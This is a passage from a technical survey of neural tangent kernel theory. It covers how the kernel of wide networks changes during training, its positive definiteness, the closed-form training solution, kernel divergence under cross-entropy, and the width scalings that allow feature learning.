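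Across 1,000 random initializations for each of 16 images, the relative variance of $\Theta(x,x)$, which is the dispersion minus 1, increased with $L/C$ at the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase but stayed small in the ordered phase. Fully connected networks show the same pattern. At the edge, the curves for different numbers of channels nearly coincided once the networks were large enough, which suggests that the relative variance there depends on $L$ and $C$ mainly through their ratio. In the chaotic phase the curves stayed apart, unlike those of comparable fully connected networks.

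They then trained the networks to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10, using 2,048 images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Full-batch gradient descent ran until the mean squared error reached 0.1 or for at most 100,000 steps, with three random seeds per setting. To see how the kernel changed, Matveev and colleagues computed its matrix $K_t$ on 256 training images and measured its rotation,

$$R_t=1-\frac{\langle K_t,K_0\rangle_F}{\lVert K_t\rVert_F\,\lVert K_0\rVert_F}.$$

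The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each treated as one long vector. Multiplying the kernel by a constant therefore does not rotate it.

Rotation generally increased with $L/C$ in all three phases. In the ordered phase with 256 channels, rotation grew about tenfold with depth while the initial dispersion hardly changed. A kernel that is nearly the same for every random draw can therefore still change considerably during training. The rank correlation between initial dispersion and final rotation was only 0.45 across the ordered networks, but it was stronger in the other two phases.

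The fully connected networks that Matveev and colleagues trained for comparison also rotated more with depth in the ordered phase. This seems to contradict the small changes that Seleznova and Kutyniok measured in 2020, but they trained their networks differently. They used one small learning rate for all networks, and many deep ordered networks failed to fit the data. Matveev and colleagues set the learning rate to the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of each initial kernel matrix, so that more of their networks reached the same error. The deepest ordered networks still did not train.

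Matveev and colleagues suggest that ordered networks rotate more because they need more steps. The limiting kernel may explain why. In a deep ordered network, the entries of the kernel matrix are almost equal and most of its eigenvalues are tiny. To fit labels that differ between inputs, the parameters have to move far along directions that barely change the outputs. Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because it fixes both the depth and the training time while the widths grow.

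Rotation also measures only part of the kernel's change. In the convolutional networks with small $L/C$, the kernel hardly rotated, but its overall change was as large as the initial kernel, so it had mainly been rescaled. In fully connected networks at the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase, both the rotation and the overall change became small as $L/C$ decreased. The study is limited to one family of convolutional networks and one two-class task, and it does not prove that a joint limit exists.

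### Residual connections and orthogonal weights

A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to its output. If each of the $L$ blocks has its output multiplied by $1/\sqrt L$ before the addition, its random effect on the squared length of the signal has a relative variance of order $1/(Ln)$ instead of $1/n$. These variances add up to order $1/n$ over all $L$ blocks, whatever the depth. Matveev and colleagues cite proofs that, with suitable scaling, the width and depth limits of residual networks can be exchanged, so depth proportional to width creates no separate regime. But they also cite linear recurrent networks, in which finite-width effects persist even when depth grows only like the square root of width.

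The limiting kernel loses information with depth even when the network has residual connections. Hayou and colleagues show that for ReLU blocks without scaling, the kernel grows exponentially with depth. When divided by its size, it approaches the same uninformative form as at the edge of chaos, with an error of order $\log(L)/L$ for every value of $\sigma_w$. Scaling block $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt\ell$ reduces the growth to a power of $L$ and slows the approach to order $1/\log L$. On MNIST at depth 30, the unscaled network's kernel failed, while the scaled network's kernel reached 97% accuracy. At depth 300 both kernels failed, although the trained networks themselves still exceeded 98%.

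Orthogonal weight matrices remove a different part of the randomness. A random orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, whereas a Gaussian one preserves it only on average. With square orthogonal matrices, the random factors are exactly 1 in a linear network, and also in one that uses the absolute value as its activation, since that changes only signs. With ReLU, the fraction of the squared length that falls on active neurons is still random. The variance of a forward factor drops only from $5/n$ to about $3/n$, so the factors still compound with depth.

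For tanh, the improvement is greater. Guillen and Gerken (2026), in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, derived layer-by-layer recursions for the order $1/n$ corrections to the statistics of the outputs and the kernel, including those that govern the first changes in training. For a single input, the corrections level off as depth increases if the weights are orthogonal, but not if they are Gaussian. The recursions closely match samples of random networks. However, the infinite-width kernel is the same for both kinds of weights, so orthogonal weights do not preserve the information that the limiting kernel loses with depth.

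## How the loss and the length of training matter

Theorem 2 covers training up to a time $T$ that stays fixed as the widths grow, and only if the integral $\int_0^T\lVert d_t\rVert\,dt$ stays bounded. In practice, people train until the loss is small enough, without fixing $T$ in advance. Whether the kernel stays fixed that long depends mainly on whether the integral stays finite as $T$ goes to infinity. It does for squared error if the limiting kernel is positive definite on the training inputs, but it does not for cross-entropy with ordinary labels.

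### Squared error without a time limit

For squared error, the earlier bound on the total push, $T\lVert d_0\rVert$, is useless for unlimited $T$. A better one uses the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix $K_t$ on the $N$ training inputs. If that eigenvalue never falls below some $\lambda>0$, the equation $\dot r=-\tfrac1N K_t r$ makes the error decay at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t/N}$, and for every $T$

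$$\int_0^T\lVert d_t\rVert\,dt\;\le\;\lVert d_0\rVert\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t/N}\,dt\;=\;\frac N\lambda\,\lVert d_0\rVert.$$

This doesn't yet extend Theorem 2 to unlimited time. The required width may grow with $T$, so we cannot fix a network and let $T$ go to infinity. The bound also assumes that the eigenvalue stays positive during training, which is part of what we want to prove.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* closes this gap. It assumes hidden layers of equal or proportional width, distinct training inputs, an activation function with a bounded and Lipschitz derivative, and a limiting kernel matrix with smallest eigenvalue $\lambda>0$. Then, with probability close to 1 for large $n$,

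$$\sup_{t\ge0}\lVert K_t-K_0\rVert_F=O\big(n^{-1/2}\big),\qquad \sup_{t\ge0}\big|f_t(x)-f^{\mathrm{lin}}_t(x)\big|=O\big(n^{-1/2}\big).$$

Here $f^{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the network's linearization, its first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around their initial values. The linearization's kernel stays fixed at $K_0$ during training.

The proof tracks the parameters instead of the individual layers. Let $J(\theta)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $N$ training outputs, so that $K=JJ^T$. In a ball of fixed radius around the initial parameters, $J$ has norm at most a constant $M$ and changes by at most order $1/\sqrt n$ per unit of distance. (The paper proves this for the standard parameterization. Its lemma for the NTK parameterization omits the factor $1/\sqrt n$, which its theorem requires.) *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* uses a slightly weaker bound with an extra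 power of $\ln n$, because the largest of $n$ normally distributed output weights grows slowly with $n$.

As long as the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ is at least $\lambda/3$, the error decays like $e^{-\lambda t/(3N)}$. The parameters move at a speed of at most $M\lVert r\rVert/N$, so the total distance they travel is less than

$$R=\frac{3M\,\lVert r(0)\rVert}{\lambda}.$$

For large $n$, the kernel matrix starts within $\lambda/3$ of its limit and changes by less than $\lambda/3$ anywhere in the ball of radius $R$, so its smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda/3$ throughout the ball. A first-exit argument like the one in Zhu's Lean proof then shows that the parameters never leave the ball, so the bounds hold for all time.

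The outputs also stay close to those of the linearization, because errors that the changing kernel causes early in training decay along with the residuals. The result also holds for gradient descent with finite steps if the learning rate is below $2N/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix.

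The width this proof requires grows like $1/\lambda^4$ as $\lambda$ shrinks, because the radius $R$ grows like $1/\lambda$ and the kernel's change within the ball must stay below a multiple of $\lambda$. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) quotes a later result that requires a width growing only like $1/\lambda^2$.

### Why the limiting kernel is positive definite on the sphere

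All of this depends on $\lambda>0$. Jacot and colleagues added a proof of this condition to their paper for inputs on the unit sphere and non-polynomial Lipschitz activation functions. They reduce the claim to the first hidden layer and prove it there with a power series.

For the reduction, recall that $\Theta_\infty^{(\ell+1)}=\Theta_\infty^{(\ell)}\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}+\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$. The entrywise product of two kernels without negative eigenvalues has no negative eigenvalues either, so it is enough to show that $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is positive definite. For any coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_N$,

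$$\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\,\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i c_i\,\sigma(u_i)\Big)^2\Big]+\beta^2\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^2,$$

where the $u_i$ are jointly normal with covariance $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$. If $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ is positive definite, no $u_i$ is a combination of the others, and we can vary one of them while holding the rest fixed. Since $\sigma$ is not constant, the first sum can then vanish almost surely only if every $c_i$ is zero. Positive definiteness therefore passes from each layer to the next, and only $\Sigma^{(2)}$ remains.

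On the unit sphere, all first-layer preactivations have the same variance, $s^2=1/n_0+\beta^2$, so $\Sigma^{(2)}$ depends only on their correlation $\rho$. Now expand the function $z\mapsto\sigma(sz)$ in Hermite polynomials $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$, which have increasing degree and are orthonormal under the standard normal distribution. For standard normal variables $X$ and $Y$ with correlation $\rho$, the mean of $h_i(X)h_j(Y)$ is $\rho^i$ if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. If the expansion has coefficients $a_i$, then

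$$\Sigma^{(2)}=\beta^2+\sum_{i=0}^\infty a_i^2\,\rho^i,\qquad \rho=\frac{x\cdot x'+n_0\beta^2}{1+n_0\beta^2}.$$

Because $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, infinitely many of the $a_i$ are nonzero.

A theorem of Gneiting, which generalizes a result of Schoenberg, completes the proof. A power series in $x\cdot x'$ with nonnegative coefficients is positive definite on spheres of every dimension exactly when infinitely many even and infinitely many odd powers have positive coefficients. To see why both kinds are needed, suppose the inputs come in pairs, $x$ and $-x$, with opposite coefficients in the quadratic form. Even powers have the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so their contributions cancel. If the series has only finitely many odd powers, then with enough pairs, some nonzero choice of these coefficients makes the odd contributions cancel too.

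A polynomial activation function leaves only finitely many powers of either kind. Jacot and colleagues remark that the kernel of a network with one hidden layer is then not positive definite on the sphere for some input dimensions.

### What the bias contributes

With a bias ($\beta>0$), expanding $(x\cdot x'+n_0\beta^2)^i$ gives a positive coefficient for every power of $x\cdot x'$ up to the $i$-th. If infinitely many $a_i$ are nonzero, all powers therefore appear, even when the indices $i$ of those coefficients are all even or all odd.

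Without biases, $\rho=x\cdot x'$, and each Hermite coefficient contributes only its own power. For ReLU this is a real restriction, because $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12(z+|z|)$ has only one odd part, the linear one. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, studied this kernel for one hidden layer. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) reproduces their closed formula. For inputs of length 1 with $u=x\cdot x'$, it is, up to a constant factor,

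$$\kappa(u)=\frac2\pi\,u\,(\pi-\arccos u)+\frac1\pi\sqrt{1-u^2}=u+\frac2\pi\,u\arcsin u+\frac1\pi\sqrt{1-u^2}.$$

The last two terms are even in $u$, so the only odd power is $u$ itself.

*Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) constructs a counterexample from this, using more than $d$ pairs of opposite points $x$ and $-x$ in $d$ dimensions. Some nonzero labels on these points change sign between $x$ and $-x$ and are orthogonal to every linear function. The kernel matrix maps these labels to zero.

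On the circle, three pairs are enough. Place six inputs 60 degrees apart and label them $+1$ and $-1$ in turn. With the normalization in which an input has kernel value 1 with itself, the values at 60, 120 and 180 degrees are 0.471, $-0.029$ and 0. The eigenvalue of the alternating pattern is

$$1-2\times0.471+2\times(-0.029)-0=0.$$

If the outputs start at zero, gradient flow with this kernel never reduces the error at all. A greater width would not help. Since $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, a bias-free network with one hidden ReLU layer satisfies

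$$f(x)-f(-x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,w_j\cdot x,$$

which is linear in $x$ for any weights. No such network can represent the alternating labels. Basri and colleagues showed in 2019 that shallow networks without biases have this problem with odd frequencies in general.

Adding biases with $\beta=0.1$ in the NTK parameterization raises the eigenvalue of the alternating pattern to 0.021. The network can now learn the labels, but the error along this pattern takes about 280 units of time to fall by a factor of $e$, compared with about 6 for a constant error. A second hidden layer also makes the kernel positive definite, even without biases, because the correlation that reaches that layer mixes the linear term with even powers.

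### Inputs that are not on the sphere

Inputs in real data rarely have equal lengths, and later work removes this condition. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove that the kernel is positive definite on any closed and bounded set of inputs, for fully connected and residual ReLU networks with biases. For the residual networks, they append a 1 to each input and rescale the result to length 1. This maps the inputs into the upper half of a sphere in one more dimension. Distinct inputs stay distinct and no two become opposite, so the problematic pairs cannot occur.

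For other activation functions, *The positivity of the neural tangent kernel* (Carvalho, Costa and colleagues, 2025) proves that the kernel is positive definite whenever the activation function is not a polynomial. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* relies on this result for deep networks with biases. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023) reviews an older criterion, which requires that the activation function be analytic and non-polynomial and that no two inputs be multiples of each other. The condition on the inputs also excludes the opposite pairs in the counterexample.

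None of these results gives a useful lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. For two inputs of length 1 with a small angle $\theta$ between them, the kernel matrix of a network with one hidden ReLU layer has 1 on the diagonal and about $1-\theta/(2\pi)$ off the diagonal. Its smaller eigenvalue is therefore about $\theta/(2\pi)$, which is only 0.0016 when $\theta = 0.01$.

### The solution, one component at a time

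With a fixed kernel and squared error, each component of the error decays at its own rate, which leads to an explicit formula for the outputs. Let $K$ be the limiting kernel matrix on the training inputs, and let $K/N$ have eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$ and orthonormal eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$. The residuals at time $t$ are

$$r(t)=\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\mu_it}\,\big(v_i\cdot r(0)\big)\,v_i.$$

For an arbitrary input $x$, let $k(x)$ be the vector of kernel values $\Theta_\infty(x,x_i)$. Integrating the flow equation gives

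$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-k(x)^TK^{-1}\big(I-e^{-tK/N}\big)\,r(0).$$

As $t$ goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes. Writing $\mathbf f_0$ for the vector of initial outputs on the training inputs and $y$ for the labels, we get

$$f_\infty(x)=k(x)^TK^{-1}y+\Big(f_0(x)-k(x)^TK^{-1}\mathbf f_0\Big).$$

Jacot and colleagues give the same end point, although the expansion in eigenvectors that they print just before it has a sign error.

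The term with $y$ is kernel regression, and it is the same for every random initialization. Jacot and colleagues note that it is the most probable function under a Gaussian process with covariance $\Theta_\infty$ that is required to pass through the labels. The bracketed term is what remains of the random initial function. It is zero at every training input and has mean zero elsewhere.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* works out the variance of the bracket. The initial function has covariance $\Sigma^{(L)}$, while training uses $\Theta_\infty$, so both kernels appear:

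$$\mathrm{Var}\,f_\infty(x)=\Sigma(x,x)-2\,k(x)^TK^{-1}s(x)+k(x)^TK^{-1}SK^{-1}k(x),$$

where $s(x)$ and $S$ contain the values of $\Sigma=\Sigma^{(L)}$ in the same arrangement as $k(x)$ and $K$. If only the last layer trains, the two kernels are equal, and the trained networks are samples from the Bayesian posterior. If all layers train, the outputs are still Gaussian but are generally not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

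The earlier example, a network with one hidden ReLU layer and $\beta=0.1$, illustrates the formula when there is a single training point $x$. The kernel is 0.52 for an input with itself and 0.096 for perpendicular inputs, so if training raises the output at $x$ by 1, it raises the output at a perpendicular input by $0.096/0.52=0.185$. After training, networks with different random initializations agree exactly at $x$, but the standard deviation of their outputs at the perpendicular input falls only from 0.515 to 0.489.

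The unequal rates are also an argument for early stopping, or ending training before the loss reaches its minimum. Training fits components with large eigenvalues first, and Jacot and colleagues suggest that the slow ones are typically noisier.

The slow components affect the training curve less than one would expect from the smallest eigenvalue. Marreddy and Liu trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The usual convergence bound, which assumes that the whole error decays at the slowest rate, stayed almost flat while the actual loss fell quickly. They found that the labels had very small components along the slow eigenvectors. Over most of the spectrum, the squared components of the labels were proportional to the square of the eigenvalue, and the squared components of the residuals were proportional to the eigenvalue.

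Two nearly identical inputs show where the square comes from. The slow eigenvector is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the angle $\theta$ between the inputs. If similar inputs have similar labels, $y_1-y_2$ is also at most proportional to $\theta$, so the squared component of the labels along this eigenvector is at most proportional to $\theta^2$. If the labels of similar inputs differed sharply, this bound would fail and training would depend on the slow rate.

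### Experiments with squared error

Jacot and colleagues' regression experiments, which tested whether the kernel stays constant, also test this solution. On their batch of 512 MNIST digits, the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first is much larger than the others because they did not centre the kernel. With $\beta=1$ instead of 0.1, the gap between the first two was about ten times bigger, which they say makes training harder.

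In the straight-line test, the initial error was half of the second component, so the predicted size of the error is $0.5\,e^{-0.00108\,t}$. The measured curve approached this prediction as the width increased. The test ran for only about four of that component's time constants, and the choice of target left all other components at zero. The test therefore does not cover the slow end of the spectrum, where unlimited training time would matter most.

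The experiment with four points on the unit circle reaches the end point of training. If the points were evenly spaced, which the paper does not specify, the slowest rate for its network of depth 4 would be about 0.04, and the error would fall by a factor of about $e^{40}$ after 1,000 steps. The close match with the predicted Gaussian distribution at widths 50 and 1,000 therefore supports the formula for $f_\infty$, at least in this easy case.

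*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* includes longer and larger tests. In one, ReLU networks with three hidden layers were trained on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps at a learning rate of 1.0. As the width $n$ grew, the relative change in the kernel fell almost as fast as $1/n$, although the theorem guarantees only $1/\sqrt n$. In another, a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 was trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images, and the kernel at initialization predicted the training curves more accurately than the limiting kernel did. This fits the earlier estimate that random initialization causes most of the kernel's error in a wide network.

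The linearization tracked a residual network with 1,024 channels trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using squared error and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. In a separate comparison, the gap between networks and their linearizations grew as the dataset grew from 32 to 4,096 images, and shrank as the networks got wider.

### Cross-entropy with one training point

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. With two classes and one output $f$, the network assigns the probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$ to class 1. For an input from that class, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-f})$ and the training direction is

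$$d=\frac{1}{1+e^{f}},$$

which is the probability the network still assigns to the wrong class. It is always less than 1, so the total push up to time $T$ is less than $T$, and Theorem 2 applies to any fixed stretch of training. But $d$ is never zero for a finite output, so training never finishes.

Take a single training input with a constant kernel value $k$ and an initial output of 0. The equation $df/dt=k/(1+e^f)$ has the solution

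$$f_t+e^{f_t}=1+kt.$$

For large $t$, the output is close to $\ln(kt)$ and the residual to $1/(kt)$. Since $df/dt=k\,d$, the total push is exactly $f_t/k$, which grows like the logarithm of time. With squared error and a target of 1, the residual is $e^{-kt}$ and the total push never exceeds $1/k$. For $k=1$ the numbers are:

| Time | Residual, squared error | Total push, squared error | Residual, cross-entropy | Total push, cross-entropy |
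|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.18 |
| 100 | below $10^{-43}$ | 1.00 | 0.010 | 4.57 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 0.00010 | 9.21 |

To see what the growing output does to the kernel, we can return to the network with one hidden layer and a linear activation function. Its exact relation between kernel and output, $\Theta_t^2=\Theta_0^2+\tfrac4n(f_t^2-f_0^2)$, holds for any loss. Starting from $f_0=0$ and $\Theta_0=2$, it gives

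$$\Theta_t=2\sqrt{1+\frac{f_t^2}{n}}.$$

At any finite width $n$, the output and the kernel both go to infinity under cross-entropy. But the kernel changes noticeably only once the output is comparable to $\sqrt n$, and the output grows logarithmically with training time. The kernel grows by 10% in roughly 50 units of time at width 100, but the same change takes more than $10^{19}$ units at width 10,000.

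The result depends on the order of the limits. The kernel stays constant if the width goes to infinity at a fixed training time, but it diverges if the training time goes to infinity at any fixed width.

### Divergence in deep networks

Yu and colleagues prove that deep ReLU networks, with or without residual connections, also fail to keep a constant kernel under cross-entropy. Let $\lambda>0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on $N$ training inputs. For any width and any initial parameters, there are two inputs for which

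$$\sup_{t\ge0}\big|\Theta_t(x,x')-\Theta_\infty(x,x')\big|\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{2N^2}.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the kernel stayed closer to its limit than this for all time. The smallest eigenvalue of the empirical kernel matrix would then stay above a positive constant, and the loss would keep falling until every residual was zero, which requires infinite outputs at all training inputs.

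Infinite outputs are incompatible with a bounded kernel, as a short calculation for the fully connected networks confirms. Let $m$ be the width, $\alpha_j$ the activations of the last hidden layer and $W_j$ the output weights, so that $f=\sum_jW_j\alpha_j$. In Yu and colleagues' scaling, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $W_j$ is $\alpha_j$, and the derivative with respect to the bias of an active neuron is $\sqrt{2/m}\,W_j$. These parameters alone contribute

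$$\sum_j\alpha_j^2+\frac2m\sum_{j\ \text{active}}W_j^2\;\ge\;2\sqrt{\frac2m}\,|f(x)|$$

to $\Theta(x,x)$. If the output grows without bound, the kernel must too. As in the linear example, the output has to reach the order of $\sqrt m$ before this bound matters.

The lower bound in the theorem does not shrink with width, but it can be tiny. For 60,000 training images, $2N^2$ is 7.2 billion. The argument supports the larger value $\lambda/N$, since an $N\times N$ matrix with entries of at most $\varepsilon$ can shift an eigenvalue by at most $N\varepsilon$. Neither value indicates when the kernel departs from its limit. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that wide networks stay close to this limit early in training, so their theorem is compatible with Theorem 2.

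They also do not show whether the kernel tends to infinity. The contradiction argument assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical kernel matrix stays above a positive constant, and under that assumption the outputs must diverge. The eigenvalue might instead approach zero during training.

The kernel appeared to diverge in two experiments. In the first, a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 was trained for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 on six equally spaced points of the unit circle with alternating labels. A bias-free network with one hidden layer cannot fit these data, but this network had biases and more layers. Its outputs at all six points kept growing in magnitude while the kernel moved away from its initial values. In the second, a four-layer network of width 500 was trained for 100,000 epochs to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and it behaved similarly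 at three selected points.

At such widths, the change appeared much sooner than the example with one input would suggest. One likely reason is that the labels are hard to fit. With a fixed kernel matrix $K$, changing the training outputs by a vector $\Delta$ moves the parameters by a distance of $\sqrt{\Delta^TK^{-1}\Delta}$. If $\Delta$ lies along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, this distance is $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt\lambda$, so alternating labels that lie along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue move the parameters much further than a single label does.

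*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* had already reported signs of this in 2019. With cross-entropy loss, some outputs grew indefinitely late in training, and networks that had deviated from their linearization early ended up far from it. The deviation began later in wider networks. On the full MNIST training set, a network with two hidden layers of width 2,048 behaved much like its linearization throughout the experiment.

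### Keeping the kernel fixed under cross-entropy

Training with cross-entropy changes the kernel because the loss has no minimum at finite network outputs when the labels are certain. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, by Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, proves that two changes to the training objective keep the kernel constant however long training runs. The proof requires a smooth, non-polynomial activation function with a Lipschitz derivative.

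One of the changes is a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters. With a strength $\gamma>0$, the objective becomes

$$C(f_\theta)+\frac\gamma2\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Gradient flow never increases this objective, and the penalty starts at zero. The penalty can therefore never exceed the initial loss $C_0$, which means that

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\le\sqrt{2C_0/\gamma}$$

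at all times. This radius doesn't grow with the width, and within it the derivatives of the outputs change by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, up to a power of $\ln n$. The kernel is therefore constant in the limit, and the network stays within the same order of its linearization for all $t\ge0$. Ordinary labels are allowed, and the kernel need not be positive definite.

The penalty also changes what the network learns. In the example with one training input, the output now follows $df/dt=k\,d-\gamma f$ and stops changing when the two terms balance. For $k=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, it stops at $f\approx3.36$, where the network assigns a probability of 96.6% to the correct class. The residual stays at 0.034, so the total push grows in proportion to time, faster than without the penalty. The condition of Theorem 2 therefore fails, but the kernel stays constant because the penalty pulls the parameters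 back.

The alternative is to give every class a positive target probability, as in label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 with a slightly smaller number. If the target for class 1 is $p<1$, the training direction is $p-1/(1+e^{-f})$, which is zero at the finite output $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Near that point, the residual decays exponentially at the rate $k\,p(1-p)$, and the total push is finite, as with squared error. This case does require a positive definite kernel.

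How close $p$ is to 1 makes a large difference. At $p=0.95$, the final output is 2.9, and the residual eventually falls by a factor of $e$ every 21 units of time for $k=1$. At $p=0.999$, the output is 6.9 and the time is about 1,000. The general theorem expresses this through a constant $\mu_C$ for which

$$2\mu_C\,\big(C-\inf C\big)\le\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2$$

wherever the loss is no larger than a bound on its initial value, with the gradient taken with respect to the outputs. The required width grows as $\mu_C$ shrinks, and $\mu_C$ tends to zero as the targets approach certainty.

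With several classes, the network has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities. Adding the same number to all outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged, so without a penalty the theorem controls only the differences between outputs, unless one class's output is fixed as a reference. The kernel here is that of the outputs before the softmax, which is treated as part of the loss. If the softmax is treated as part of the network instead, the kernel is not constant.

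Plenk and colleagues repeated the test with odd and even MNIST digits and tracked the kernel at three inputs. With ordinary labels, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With a penalty of $\gamma=0.01$, it stayed almost constant even at fairly small widths. With label smoothing and no penalty, it stabilized, but only after moving far from its initial value. They attribute this to the small $\mu_C$, which greatly increases the width needed for a constant kernel.

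## Scalings, architectures and step sizes under which the kernel changes

So far, widening a network of fixed depth has always reduced or postponed the change in its kernel. This depends on the factor of $1/\sqrt n$ in front of the output. If that factor is $1/n$ instead, and the learning rate is scaled to match, the kernel changes by about the same amount at every width. Kernels also change in infinitely wide networks that have a nonlinear output or one narrow layer, and in wide networks trained with very large gradient steps.

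### Dividing the output by the width

Take the network with one hidden layer again, without biases, and change only the factor in front:

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Every derivative of the output is now smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The kernel is smaller by a factor of $n$, and the network would hardly train. Multiplying the learning rate by $n$ makes up for this. With that multiplier included, the kernel is the same average over neurons as in the 2018 scaling, and at initialization it converges to the same limit. But the neurons now move much further:

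$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i)\,d_t(x_i),\qquad \frac{dw_j}{dt}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,d_t(x_i)\,x_i.$$

In the 2018 scaling, both right-hand sides have an extra factor of $1/\sqrt n$. In the $1/n$ scaling, each neuron contributes only about $1/n$ to the output, so the output can change by a fixed amount only if the individual neurons do too.

A linear activation function again allows an exact calculation. Let the output have a factor of $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, and multiply the learning rate by $n^{2\beta-1}$. For a single training input of length 1,

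$$\Theta_t^2=\Theta_0^2+4\,n^{2\beta-2}\big(f_t^2-f_0^2\big).$$

The last column of the table assumes that the kernel starts at 2 and that the output rises from 0 to 1.

| Output factor | Learning rate multiplied by | Typical initial output | Change in a neuron | Kernel's change at width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/2}$ | $1$ | $1$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0001 |
| $n^{-3/4}$ | $n^{1/2}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.01 |
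| $n^{-1}$ | $n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $1$ | 0.83 |

With a factor of $1/n$, the kernel grows by 41% at width 100, at width 10,000 and in the limit.

The law of large numbers still applies in that limit, but to a distribution of neurons $\rho_t(a,w)$ that changes during training. The kernel at time $t$ is the average over $\rho_t$ of a single neuron's contribution. Huang and Deng give the equation for this distribution,

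$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\nabla\Psi_t\big),\qquad \Psi_t(a,w)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_t(x_i)\,a\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i),$$

where the formula for $\Psi_t$ follows from the motion of the neurons. Physicists call this a mean-field limit, because each neuron responds to the others only through their average, which enters through $d_t$. The kernel is still deterministic at every moment, but it is no longer constant. It depends on the labels and the loss, and computing it requires following the whole distribution through training.

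### Which scalings have a fixed kernel

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a large family of scalings for fully connected networks of any depth. Each weight matrix is multiplied by $n^{-a_\ell}$, its entries are initialized with standard deviation $n^{-b_\ell}$, and the learning rate is proportional to $n^{-c}$. They call a choice of exponents stable if the hidden activations start at order one and neither they nor the outputs grow with width, and nontrivial if training changes the output in the limit.

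For stable and nontrivial choices in the family, the outcome depends on a single exponent $r$, where $n^{-r}$ is the size of the change in the last hidden layer's activations. If $r=0$, the network learns features, and the average product of its activations at two inputs, $\tfrac1n\,\alpha(x)\cdot\alpha(x')$, changes too. If $r>0$, the network does not learn features, and its outputs instead follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

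The 2018 scaling has $r=\tfrac12$, as does the usual software convention if the learning rate falls like $1/n$, which is necessary for stable training. In the table above, $r=1-\beta$, so every output factor between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$ gives a fixed kernel, and only $1/n$ gives feature learning.

For deep networks, Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parameterization, a scaling in which every layer learns features. They write it in the software convention. Under their conversion rule, it is equivalent to changing the last layer's factor in Jacot and colleagues' network from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$ and multiplying the learning rate by $n$, with everything else unchanged. A weight between two hidden layers then moves by about $1/\sqrt n$, which still vanishes as $n$ grows, but each neuron in the next layer receives $n$ such changes. With the forward factor of $1/\sqrt n$, these changes shift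 the neuron's preactivation by about $n\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}=1$.

*Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) shows that when the hidden layers also have a factor of $1/n$, the preactivations at random initialization tend to zero in every layer after the first. These networks can still learn features in all layers after the first gradient step.

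Yang and Hu prove their classification for tanh and for smooth approximations to ReLU, with a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows. The restriction on the activation function is necessary. In a linear network with one hidden layer, training only the input weights can change the hidden activations by a fixed amount, yet the kernel stays constant because the output is linear in those weights.

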